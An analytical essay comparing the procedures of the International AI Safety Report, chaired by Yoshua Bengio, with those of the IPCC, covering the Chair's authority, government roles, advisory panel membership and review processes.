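# How the International AI Safety Report's procedures differ from those of the IPCC, and why

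## The two assessments and their rules

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a recurring review of research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, making images or programming. The UK government commissioned it in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, has chaired it from the start. Its founders said they were inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for the world's governments since 1988. The two share most of their principles but follow different procedures. Governments must approve the summary of an IPCC report line by line before it is published, whereas no government approves any part of the Report, and Bengio makes the final decisions on its text.

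### What an assessment is for

A scientific assessment is a structured judgement by experts on what existing research shows, written for people who have to make decisions. The experts do no new research for it. The IPCC does not run studies or monitor the climate. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), which set the Report's mandate, likewise limited it to summarising the best existing research and identifying where more is needed. An assessment also has rules on who writes it, who sees the drafts, whose objections the writers must act on and who vouches for the result. An ordinary review article has few such rules.

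Governments want a scientific assessment partly because no ministry can read all the research itself. On climate alone, researchers publish thousands of papers a year, as the Bulgarian Ministry of Environment and Water's *About IPCC* notes. An assessment also helps diplomacy, because countries that accept the same account of the facts can spend their negotiations on what to do about them. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Climate Change Assessments*, a review of the IPCC's procedures, credits the IPCC with keeping governments and scientists in a working dialogue since 1988.

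In the Report's second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add an argument about timing for AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly and evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Although an assessment cannot speed up the evidence, it can give a government a fair idea of how much there is so far.

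### The IPCC

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it the same year. Its members are governments, 195 by its own count, rather than scientists. Their representatives meet in plenary at least once a year and, according to the IPCC, decide by consensus on the budget, the work programme, the scope and outline of each report, and the rules of procedure. They also elect the Chair and the Bureau, the scientists who lead the work for one assessment cycle.

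Other scientists write the assessments, as volunteers. They number in the hundreds and enlist hundreds more to contribute on particular points (IPCC, 2024). Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, and the Bureau selects from their lists and may add people whose published work qualifies them. The IPCC's procedures, as amended in October 2013, also require the Bureau to aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of men and women, a mix of newcomers and experienced authors, and normally two or more authors from developing countries (IPCC, 2013). The Bureau must then report to the governments on how far it met those aims.

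The IPCC divides its work among three Working Groups, each led by elected co-chairs. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and how societies adapt to them, and Working Group III ways to limit it. Each group produces a volume of the Assessment Report, with long technical chapters and a short Summary for Policymakers. A Synthesis Report of 30 to 50 pages, with its own summary, then combines their findings. The IPCC also publishes Special Reports on single issues and, through a separate task force, guidelines for counting a country's greenhouse gas emissions.

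The procedures distinguish three kinds of government endorsement, and the words for them are easy to mix up:

- Approval means that government representatives have discussed and agreed a text line by line. The Summary for Policymakers needs it.
- Adoption means endorsement section by section. The longer part of the Synthesis Report needs it.
- Acceptance means that governments have not gone through the lines but agree that the text gives a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of its subject. The full chapters need it.

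Lead Authors remain responsible for the content of their chapters, and the cover of a full Working Group report must carry a notice that the Working Group accepted the report but did not approve it in detail.

Drafts go out for comment at least twice before any endorsement. Experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks and for at least six. Governments and experts then review the revised draft for at least eight weeks, and governments get one more round of written comments on the summary. The plenary can change these periods. Each chapter normally has two to four Review Editors, who take no part in writing it and help keep the assessment balanced and complete. After acceptance, the IPCC posts the drafts, comments and authors' responses on its website, so outsiders can see what a government asked for and how the authors responded.

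IPCC Technical Papers and supporting material, such as workshop proceedings and databases, need no approval, adoption or acceptance. Supporting material does not go through formal IPCC review either, but Technical Papers do. Lead Authors prepare a Technical Paper on a particular topic, send it to experts and governments for comment, and finish it in consultation with the Bureau. If the text does not adequately reflect a government's view, the Bureau can have that view put in a footnote. This procedure is the closest in the IPCC's rules to the way the Report works. But a Technical Paper may use only material from earlier IPCC reports, which governments have already accepted, and the Report has no such earlier material to draw on.

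### The Report

The Report originated in a statement that the UK published on 2 November 2023 as host of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the statement, the countries at the summit had agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The statement lists 29 countries, including China and the United States, as well as the European Union. The UK commissioned Bengio to chair the work and agreed to provide a Secretariat. The other governments agreed only to support the Report and send representatives to an advisory panel. These commitments are not based on a treaty or UN resolution.

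The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules three months later, in 33 short paragraphs. The Chair, who has final authority over the text, appoints a Writing Group to draft it and senior advisers to guide the writers. An Expert Advisory Panel, with one nominee from each country at Bletchley and one from the UN, comments on drafts and should meet at least twice for each report. The Secretariat handles recruitment, convenes the panel, collates its comments and coordinates the resulting edits.

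These rules cover only the first two publications and call for a review before any further report. It is unclear whether a revised version was ever made public. The UK government last updated its web page for the panel and the rules, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), in July 2025, when it recorded a new list of panel members but no new rules. The second full edition describes the main roles in much the same terms, so the 2024 text is probably still a good guide.

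More than 30 people wrote that edition, under two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. There were 24 senior advisers, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The Secretariat had nine people at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and five at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio has long worked with. Outside specialists read early drafts, while the panel, the senior advisers, civil society groups and companies read a consolidated draft. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the Report assesses. The 2024 rules set no minimum time for comments.

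The panel has changed a little since Bletchley, and New Zealand has joined. For the second edition, 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a member, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The United States still had a member, a Commerce Department lawyer, on the July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), but it is not among the countries listed in the 2026 edition.

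So far there have been three editions, each timed for a summit:

- The interim edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out on 17 May 2024, just before the summit in Seoul.
- The first full edition, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), came out on 29 January 2025, ahead of the summit in Paris. The rules had planned it for the last quarter of 2024.
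- The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, the date of the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), ahead of the summit in India. As of early October 2026 it appears to be the latest.

Between the two full editions, the writers also issued two Key Updates, short publications on a few topics. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) gives the date of the second as 25 November 2025. The Report still has no permanent host. The UK government promised in a January 2025 press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, to keep providing the Secretariat until a suitable international host could be agreed.

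### What the Report took from the IPCC

On 1 February 2024, the day it published the rules, the UK government issued a press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, which described the guiding principles as "inspired by best practice in similar initiatives such as those of the IPCC". The principles it named were comprehensiveness, objectivity, transparency and scientific assessment. The release makes no similar claim about procedures. Later wording was looser, with the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) calling the Report as a whole "inspired by" the IPCC. The UK government did the same in January 2025.

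The claim holds up well when applied to principles such as policy neutrality. The IPCC defines its Summary for Policymakers as "policy-relevant but policy-neutral", and under the 2024 rules the Report is neutral on policy and makes no recommendations. Both can still discuss remedies. Working Group III assesses ways of cutting emissions, and the Report has long chapters on managing AI risks, but the writers may not tell a government which remedy to choose.

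The Report also keeps the IPCC's requirement of balance almost unchanged. IPCC authors must present competing views that have significant scientific support, and the arguments for them. The Report's writers must state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree.

Comprehensiveness is less simple, because an assessment can only be comprehensive within its scope, which governments set in plenary for an IPCC report and the Chair sets for the Report. For the second edition, after a consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. They wanted to complement other work, including that of the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and that may well have been sensible. In the IPCC, a change of that size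 would have needed the agreement of the member governments.

Both sets of rules call for openness about sources, and the Report's rules also call for openness about contributors' interests. The IPCC relies mainly on peer-reviewed literature and admits other material under a special procedure. The Report's rules accept that some sources will not have been peer-reviewed, because the field is "developing at pace", and say that sources should be of high quality instead. The 2024 text gives the speed of AI development as a reason only for this rule. It gives no reason for the Chair's final authority or the lack of government approval.

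Those two features belong to the procedures, where the resemblance mostly ends.

| | IPCC | The Report |
|---|---|---|
| Final authority | Governments in plenary | The Chair |
| Role of governments | Members of the body | Nominators of advisers |
| Approval | Line by line, for summaries | None |
| Review | Experts, then experts and governments | Specialists, then panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society |
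| Timing | Cycles of several years | Roughly yearly, with Key Updates between |

There are three main possible explanations. The first is that AI changes so quickly that a text would be out of date by the time governments agreed on it. The second is that scientific agreement is weaker in AI, where researchers disagree about so much, including how fast it will advance, that there is too little settled knowledge for governments to endorse line by line. The third is that an advisory arrangement under one chair was politically convenient, because the UK could set it up quickly and other governments could easily join without being bound to the findings.

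## Who has the final word on the text

A group drafts the Report, as at the IPCC. For the 2026 edition, Bengio had two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and 24 other members of the Writing Group, and Bengio and colleagues count over 100 experts involved once advisers are included. Bengio's position is unusual because he both chooses the people who draft and decides the wording when they or their advisers disagree, whereas the IPCC gives those powers to different people.

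### What the Chair decides

The UK government's 2024 rules give the Chair final authority over a report's scope, the composition of the Writing Group and the content, "including wording in the final version" (paragraph 17). The Expert Advisory Panel advises him but cannot overrule him. He has "ultimate responsibility" for the report and oversees it from beginning to end (paragraph 16). He also appoints the writers and the senior advisers who guide them (paragraphs 18 and 19).

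The rules put some limits on his choice of writers. He must draw on a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise, and one of the general principles calls for experts "across a breadth of views". He does not have to invite nominations or explain his choices, but he must publish the contributors' names, and the rules call for reports to be open about the contributors' interests.

The Secretariat also has some say, because its staff manage the recruitment of writers and should advise the Chair on whom to appoint and how to make the text suitable for a policy audience. Most of the staff work for the UK government. Their advice is not public, so it is hard to know how much difference it makes.

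### How the IPCC divides these powers

At the IPCC, governments settle the scope of a report in plenary. The Bureau of the Working Group concerned, a committee of elected scientists, picks the authors, including the Coordinating Lead Authors who head each chapter. Governments have influence before and after the choice, since they nominate many of the candidates, can see the full lists of names and later hear from the Bureau how it chose.

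The Lead Authors are responsible for their chapters and, in practice, probably have close to the final word on them. The procedures acknowledge that governments will make few changes to such long and technical chapters at the session. Once governments have accepted a chapter, its authors may change the substance only to keep it consistent with the summary. Governments have much more control over the summary, which the co-chairs draft and the plenary approves.

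The IPCC's Review Editors, who take no part in the writing, check that the authors deal properly with reviewers' comments. For each chapter, the Bureau normally picks one of its own members and at least one independent expert for this role, and the authors consult them on the final draft. The Report has no equivalent. According to Bengio and colleagues, the writers and the Chair consider the feedback and use it "where appropriate", so the people who wrote a passage also judge the objections to it.

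The IPCC Chair has much less power over the text than Bengio does. The Chair leads the writing team for the Synthesis Report only, and nominates its members after consulting the co-chairs of the Working Groups. The Bureau then has to agree to the team's composition, and the Chair reports to the governments on the selection process.

These procedures take time, and their value depends on what an assessment claims to do. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, says the IPCC's nomination and selection rules give strong assurance that its authors are experts and include the breadth of the field. Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who has been in the Writing Group for all three editions of the Report, thinks the Report has a different purpose. It synthesises evidence, including evidence of where experts already agree, and he thinks it should leave forming a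 consensus to another process. On that view, the Report could use simpler selection rules because it does not claim to represent a whole field.

That is a reasonable defence, but Bommasani also points to a reason selection matters a great deal. The Report may cite work that has not been peer-reviewed, and its authors judge which sources are good enough by their originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations. Two groups of writers could apply those criteria honestly and still choose rather different evidence.

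### "Full discretion" and the 2024 rules

The Report's descriptions of who is in charge do not quite match paragraph 17. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2026 edition that the independent writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, under the Chair's leadership. Taken alone, that might suggest Bengio had given up his final say.

The Chair probably still had the final say. The UK government's interim edition of May 2024 already contained nearly the same sentence, with "collectively" in place of "jointly", and paragraph 17 certainly applied then. The UK government's 2025 edition repeated the sentence. The wording most likely means that the writers had full discretion because no government or company could dictate the text, though the Chair could still settle arguments within the team.

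The disclaimer in each edition fits this reading. It repeats paragraph 16 almost word for word, giving the Chair ultimate responsibility for the Report, but leaves out his final authority over wording. The first two editions also included the statement that the text "does not represent the views of the Chair", which was odd because he controlled the wording. The 2026 edition changed this to the more plausible "does not necessarily represent".

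The legal basis of the 2026 edition is less clear. Paragraph 15 limits everything below it, including the Chair's powers, to the first two publications. Strictly, those powers lapsed after January 2025 unless somebody renewed them, and the UK government's page for the rules shows no revision up to July 2025. The Secretariat may have issued one on the Report's own website, where the UK government now sends readers for updates, but it is more likely that everyone carried on as before without one.

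The IPCC documents changes to its procedures more clearly. The heading of the procedures lists the seven sessions between 2003 and 2013 at which governments amended them. In a March 2026 paper on its principles, the IPCC also records selective amendments during its sixth assessment cycle and a general review that began in 2020.

Accounts also differ on who agreed to the Report's rules. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, wrote that the UK government "unilaterally" set the procedures and gave the Chair full editorial control. Their paper came out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a governance programme at Oxford. It is not a hostile account, and its authors include Claire Dennis, who has worked in the Report's Secretariat, and Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, who have been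 in the Writing Group. The UK government's page for the 2025 edition describes the same rules as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". Both accounts could be right if the UK wrote the rules and the panel accepted them afterwards, but the government gives no date for the agreement. Whether the panel agreed matters a little, because members who accepted paragraph 17 would have less cause to complain about it.

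### The case for one accountable chair

The 2024 rules give no reasons for the Chair's authority, but there is a fairly good case for it based on speed, coherence and protection from government influence.

A chair who can appoint people directly saves time. The interim edition came out 15 weeks after the UK published the rules. The IPCC's two main rounds of review would normally take longer than that, even without counting the time needed to nominate authors.

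Final authority also lets a chair respond to developments after the writing has ended. Work on the 2025 edition stopped on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced that its o3 model had done far better than its predecessors on hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a two-page note in the first person. He admitted that until recently he had thought one of those tests was out of reach, and told readers to bear in mind that AI had advanced since the risk assessments were written (UK government). No IPCC author could add such a note to a summary that governments had approved.

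The note was useful, and it also gave Bengio considerable influence over what the Report emphasised. It came before the key findings, whereas the Chair's note in the interim edition had come after the conclusion. The Report's experts had disagreed about how fast AI would progress, and Bengio presented the o3 results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even speed up. The 2026 edition found that capabilities had continued to improve, so his judgement held up quite well. But a chair who expected a slowdown could have written a different note just as freely.

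Two or three people could appoint writers as quickly as one if they did not have to wait for governments, so none of this shows that speed requires a single chair. According to Mila, Bengio led the UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel released it on 1 July 2026, the year after the General Assembly created the panel.

To keep the report coherent, someone has to make sure that more than 30 writers use terms in the same way and give each risk a sensible amount of space. In the 2026 edition, the lead writers and chapter leads presumably did this from day to day, with Bengio settling whatever they could not. Pouget and colleagues connect coherence mainly with scope. An assessment that tries to please every country has to cover more topics, which makes it harder to keep coherent. This is a reason to let only a few people control the scope. Even in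 the independent report that Pouget and colleagues propose, however, policymakers might still endorse the questions. At the IPCC, authors and co-chairs from different Working Groups check the parts of their reports that overlap, which is slower but does not depend on one person's judgement.

Insulating the scientists from political pressure is the strongest of the three arguments. Pouget and colleagues warn that involving policymakers in the drafting can dilute the findings, especially where the science is uncertain and authors have to judge how likely something is. They note that critics have accused the IPCC of being too optimistic about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise. In his forewords to the first two editions, Bengio wrote that it had been important to him that the UK government agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists.

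The UK government went further and claimed that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the 2025 edition. That cannot be literally true, because government nominees and companies commented on the drafts, and the same page describes their input as valuable. It would be more defensible to say that none of them could insist on a change.

The Report is also less protected from the UK government than from others. The IPCC's member governments elect its Chair together, whereas the UK alone chose Bengio, as host of the Bletchley summit (Mila). British officials help him recruit, collate the panel's comments and coordinate the resulting edits. There is no sign that the UK has used this position to change a finding, but because it is the only government in the Secretariat, readers partly have to trust it not to. Pouget and colleagues had a similar worry about the wider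 network of government AI safety institutes as a future host. They rated its independence only "mixed", because such institutes depend on government money and are exposed to domestic politics.

They themselves propose giving editorial control to "an international group of independent academics". This would provide most of the speed, coherence and insulation that people might attribute to having a single chair. All three arguments are good reasons to keep governments out of the drafting, but they do not show that one person should decide the wording.

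Having one chair does make it clear whose judgement to question, whereas committee members can blame each other for a bad paragraph. But accountability usually also means that someone can do something about a mistake. The Report's rules include no election or term of office for the chair, no way to remove one and no procedure for correcting errors. After the first full edition, the UK government announced that Bengio would stay on "for 2025" but did not explain how a successor would be chosen.

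The IPCC has a written protocol for errors. After the press reported mistakes in its fourth assessment, it underwent an independent review in 2010 and amended its rules on preparing reports, handling errors and describing uncertainty, according to its 2026 paper. The IPCC's leaders are less visible than Bengio, but governments have more ways to hold them to account.

### The Chair's own views

Having a single chair also raises the worry that his opinions will colour the report. Bengio's are well known. In 2023 he was the first author of *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which warned that advanced AI could cause large-scale harm and that humans might lose control of it. About seven months into the job, he wrote an essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, in which he described spending a lot of time on catastrophic risks and how to reduce them.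 He has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI systems, and the 2026 edition lists it among his affiliations.

Bengio does try to keep his roles as Chair and researcher apart. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch of the second full edition, he said he was speaking as a researcher, not as Chair, when he argued that an international agreement on AI was in countries' rational interest. The distinction is not always clear. In the same interview, he said without that caveat that AI was advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, and that responsibility therefore lay with policymakers. Many readers would take this as a call to act, though it is not a policy recommendation.

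A chair's views could affect an assessment even without bad faith, because people tend to appoint colleagues whose work they know and respect. Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead of the first two editions, co-wrote the 2023 paper with Bengio, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang, all senior advisers on the 2025 edition. Any chair might have wanted such eminent researchers, but the overlap is noticeable for a body that is supposed to weigh that paper's arguments against others.

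The choice of writers can also reinforce the choice of scope. Of the 28 people in the Writing Group for the 2025 edition, 13 wrote for the next one. Those who left include Emma Strubell, known for research on AI's energy use, and Deborah Raji, who studies bias and auditing. The newcomers include Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group concerned with the transition to very advanced AI. The turnover may be innocent, because the 2026 edition dropped environmental impacts and bias as subjects, and some writers may have been busy. But once specialists in a subject have gone, fewer people inside the project can argue for bringing it back.

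Named critics so far seem to have objected to the process or the tone rather than to Bengio himself. Pouget and colleagues criticized how the UK set the rules and the Report's focus on risks over benefits, but not his opinions. They also quote the Irish member of the panel, who found the tone of the interim edition "excessively negative". That complaint comes closest to the worry about emphasis, although a mandate to write about risks could equally explain a gloomy tone.

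Bengio's defenders can point to the range of people he appointed. He described the 26 senior advisers on the interim edition as having "a wide diversity of views and backgrounds", and the lists of contributors largely support this. Hinton and Stuart Russell, both senior advisers in 2025 and 2026, have warned that AI could escape human control. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has advised on all three editions, is one of the best-known sceptics of such warnings. He and Sayash Kapoor, who joined the Writing Group for the 2025 edition and stayed for the next, argue that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread gradually. Bengio probably would not have chosen either of them if he had wanted only agreement.

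This is good evidence that Bengio did not exclude people who disagree with him, but weaker evidence of how much they influenced the text. A senior adviser comments on drafts that others have written, and one writer among more than 30 may work on only a small part. The range of views also has gaps. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and has long dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe, was not a writer or senior adviser on any edition. It is not publicly known whether Bengio asked him.

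The IPCC publishes the comments on its drafts with the writers' replies. The Report's 2024 rules do not require this, though it would help more than a longer list of names. If Narayanan objected to a passage on loss of control and Bengio kept it, readers of the finished edition would see Narayanan listed among the senior advisers but could not tell that he had objected.

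## Nominating an adviser and being a member

Governments can also object to a passage, but the weight of an objection depends on the government's role. An IPCC member government is part of the body that commissions the IPCC's reports and sets the rules, whereas a government that takes part in the International AI Safety Report nominates one person to the Expert Advisory Panel and, under the 2024 rules, has no other say in the text.

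### What an IPCC member can do

The IPCC's procedures define its members as countries that belong to the World Meteorological Organization, the UN or both, so no host has to invite them. Membership gives a government influence before anyone starts writing. Governments can nominate experts for the meeting that drafts a report's outline. The plenary then settles the outline, and can decide not to produce the report. Because the plenary works by consensus, a minority can delay a decision for a long time. Members have argued for nearly three years about when to publish their next assessment, according to the Reuters report *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026).

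The Bureau they elect has 34 scientists by the IPCC's count and must reflect a balance of regions. For day-to-day business, each government names a national focal point. In the UK this is a government climate science team, according to *Contributing to the IPCC*, a UK government guide for British experts. The focal point keeps a list of the country's experts and nominates authors from it. It also receives the first draft for information, along with the names of the people in its country asked to review the draft.

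Each government is supposed to send "one integrated set of comments" on the second draft through its focal point (IPCC). If a country's energy and environment ministries disagree about a chapter, they have to resolve this before the government submits its comments. The comments therefore represent the government's position, whoever drafted them.

All 195 IPCC members have these rights, but many make little use of them, so far fewer shape a report. In 2009 only about half regularly sent anyone to the plenary, and about a quarter took an active part. A trust fund helps delegates from developing countries to travel, but it does not give a small weather service the staff to review a draft of many hundreds of pages.

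### What a nominating country can do

A country on the Report's panel cannot vote on the Chair or refuse an outline, and it has no formal procedure for putting forward writers. Its nominee attends meetings that Bengio chairs and comments on drafts, which can still influence the Report. In his foreword to the interim edition, Bengio thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" and for its comments on the full draft (UK government). The 2026 edition describes a narrower role, in which the panel "provided technical feedback only" (Bengio and colleagues).

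The UK government's page for the panel adds a duty that is not in the 2024 rules: members "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". This is an odd duty for an adviser, because members would be expected to promote the findings even if Bengio had rejected their objections.

### Who was on the panel in July 2025

The same page lists the members as of 4 July 2025. It shows 33 seats but only 31 names, because Australia and the Philippines had not yet replaced their earlier nominees.

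One entry is almost certainly wrong. South Korea's nominee, Lee Kyoung Mu, has the same job title as Nigeria's, technical adviser to a minister of communications, innovation and digital economy. Both the interim edition and the UK government's 2025 edition place him in the department of electrical and computer engineering at Seoul National University. Somebody probably copied the title from the Nigerian row. With Lee counted as an academic, the members' job titles give the following totals:

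| Employer | Members | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| Ministries and public agencies | 15 | Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, UK, US |
| Research centres, advisory councils and expert committees | 6 | Germany, Indonesia, Netherlands, Rwanda, Spain, Ukraine |
| Universities and academies of science | 5 | Brazil, Chile, China, India, South Korea |
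| Companies | 2 | Japan, Mexico |
| International bodies | 3 | EU, OECD, UN |

Just over half of the 28 national nominees were therefore serving officials. If staff of the international bodies count as officials too, the total is 18 out of 31.

The officials had very different jobs. Mona Nemer is Canada's chief science adviser, and the nominees of New Zealand and the UK hold similar posts in single ministries. Türkiye's nominee, Ahmet Halit Hatip, by contrast, runs EU and foreign relations at the industry ministry. The academics included Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony. Sony is not among the companies that reviewed drafts of either full edition, but Kitano could comment on them as Japan's nominee.

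A few of these classifications are debatable. Haroon Sheikh works for a council that advises the Dutch government and could easily count as an official. The interim edition listed Andrea Monti under an Italian university, but by July 2025 Monti was listed as a legal expert for an undersecretary of state.

### Whom the advisers speak for

It is hard to tell whether members speak for their governments or for themselves. The UK government's 2024 rules call them "nominated representatives", and the Australian government describes Bronwyn Fox, its first nominee, as "Australia's representative". But the disclaimer in every edition says the Report does not represent the views of any government that supported it, or of any individual adviser. The rules neither tell members to consult their ministries nor forbid them to take instructions.

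Between May 2024 and July 2025, the seats of Kenya, the United Arab Emirates, the UK, the US and the OECD each passed from one named official to another. Fox, by contrast, moved from Australia's national science agency to a university between the first two lists and initially kept her seat. This suggests that some officials sit on the panel because of their jobs, whereas some of the academics were chosen as individuals, though five seats are limited evidence.

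The IPCC separates the two capacities more clearly. When observer organisations encourage experts to review a draft, those experts comment in their own names, while governments comment through their focal points. Bureau members are elected as scientists, and a representative of their government may accompany them to Bureau meetings. One person can still have both kinds of expertise. Joyce Kimutai is a climate scientist who represents Kenya at the IPCC, but in the plenary she clearly speaks for Kenya.

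On the Report's panel, if Zeng accepts a passage about losing control of AI, nobody can infer that the Chinese government accepts it. He may have checked with a ministry or given his own opinion as a researcher. This uncertainty probably makes it easier for members to speak frankly, but makes their agreement less useful to a diplomat who wants to hold a government to the findings.

### The Bletchley guest list

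The 2024 rules draw the panel from nations "present at the Bletchley Summit", whereas the UK government's later page refers to the 30 nations "invited" to it. This difference may explain why New Zealand has a seat even though the statement from Bletchley does not list it. Either way, eligibility to advise on the Report depended on whom the UK had invited to a two-day meeting in November 2023.

The published counts look inconsistent but are fairly easy to reconcile:

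- The 2024 rules mention 31 nominees from nations, plus one from the UN. The 31 must include the EU, because the interim edition lists 30 countries, the EU and the UN.
- The OECD had joined by January 2025, which brought the panel to 33 seats.
- The 2026 edition has one fewer, 32, because the United States is missing.

The 2026 edition also refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct as a combined total, though a hasty reader could take it to mean more than 30 countries.

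The rules call for a review of the panel's membership after each summit, but the July 2025 list, which came after the Seoul and Paris summits, has the same 30 countries as the interim edition. The rules also have no procedure for other countries to apply.

The list has large geographic gaps. It includes only three of Africa's 54 countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and three from Latin America (Brazil, Chile and Mexico). No country in North Africa, Central Asia or the Caribbean has a seat, and neither does any small Pacific island state. The EU and six of its member governments each have a nominee, which gives them seven seats, one more than Africa and Latin America combined. The list is more representative by population, since well over half of the world's people live in the 30 countries, which include China, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil.

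The IPCC also started small, with delegates from only 30 countries at its first session in 1988. But the other countries could have attended, and the IPCC's first chair, Bert Bolin, soon worked to bring in more developing countries. He argued that many of them did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had played no part.

An IPCC member can still choose not to attend meetings. When reports suggested that the United States would miss a plenary in Hangzhou in February 2025, the IPCC replied that all 195 members receive invitations and decide for themselves whether to attend (Hindustan Times' *US skips key climate meet, fanning fears it will ditch UN framework*). In January 2026 the White House said it intended to withdraw from the IPCC altogether, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate*. Reuters still counted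 195 members that October. Although a government can choose to leave the IPCC, the host of a summit cannot exclude it.

### Representation and expertise

Bolin's argument applies to AI as well. A government that had no part in choosing the subject, the writers or the advisers can dismiss the Report as an account of other countries' worries. The change of scope in 2026 gives this complaint some substance, because the new edition lacks the 2025 edition's separate chapters on the global divide in AI research and on market concentration. Those may be the most pressing subjects for a country that buys its AI from a few foreign companies.

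States made similar points when the General Assembly appointed the UN Scientific Panel in February 2026. Iran, which was not on the Bletchley list, said the voice of developing countries "must be heard". The UK listed independence, scientific rigour and the ability to reflect diverse perspectives among the "essential ingredients for the Panel's legitimacy" (Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). The UK would find it hard to argue that reflecting diverse perspectives matters much less for the Report.

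Defenders of a small panel can reply that a technical synthesis needs people who understand the research, and that they are concentrated in a few places. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, reports that companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and universities only 15. More than 70% of new AI PhDs were going into industry by 2022, and the leading companies are mostly in North America and Europe. On this view, advisers from another 165 governments would add little to a passage on how to test a model, and waiting for their comments would delay it. Kimutai raised the opposite concern, telling Reuters that a process that moves very quickly "wouldn't be inclusive".

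The reply is right about speed, but it does not fit the panel very well. The UK based the panel on representation, though only of countries it had invited. The rules set no test of expertise for nominees and leave the choice entirely to governments, which mostly chose officials. A purely technical panel would probably have had fewer ministry staff and more researchers.

Some of the evidence also depends on local knowledge. Bengio and colleagues write that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Researchers who work in those regions are more likely to know how people there use it and what goes wrong. The IPCC tries to include this knowledge through its choice of writers, and its chapters usually have one coordinating lead author from a developing country and one from a developed country. The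 2026 AI Safety Report's writers nearly all work at institutions in Europe or North America, with Concordia AI in Beijing as the clearest exception. This makes it more important for the report's advisers to come from a wide range of countries.

### The proposal for two reports

In August 2024, between the interim and first full editions, Pouget and colleagues published the most detailed analysis of this trade-off. They found the process "not wholly inclusive", with only a few dozen countries involved, most of them rich. They did not think adding governments would fix this, because the aims conflict. Scientific rigour alone does not persuade governments to accept findings, so their perspectives have to be represented. But a larger membership slows the work and widens the scope, since many countries care at least as much about missing out on AI's benefits as about its risks. Britain and the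 United States might then worry that the discussion of risks was being diluted.

Pouget and colleagues proposed solving this with two reports. The UN would run a broad process modelled on the IPCC, in which member states would help produce an assessment over several years. They thought the negotiation itself would be valuable, because the same officials would meet again in other forums and could build on what they had agreed. Meanwhile, independent scientists would continue the annual report on advanced AI, with a permanent host and more countries involved than at Bletchley. The UN could formally request that report as a source for its own, though Pouget and colleagues warned that close ties might slow the scientists down or put pressure on their findings.

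This is a sensible division of labour, but it depends on governments funding both reports and giving both their attention. Pouget and colleagues admitted that a process like the IPCC's might be too ambitious for AI. They also wrote that if only one process were possible, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable option. So although they valued the speed and independence of the British model, they would not have chosen it as the world's only assessment.

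They did not expect the annual report to include every country either. They thought the "absolute minimum" for its host was to draw in the countries most involved in developing and deploying advanced AI. This counted against the OECD, where China was unlikely to be an equal partner. The panel met that standard in 2024, when it had nominees from both China and the United States. The panel listed in the 2026 edition does not meet it, because it has no American nominee.

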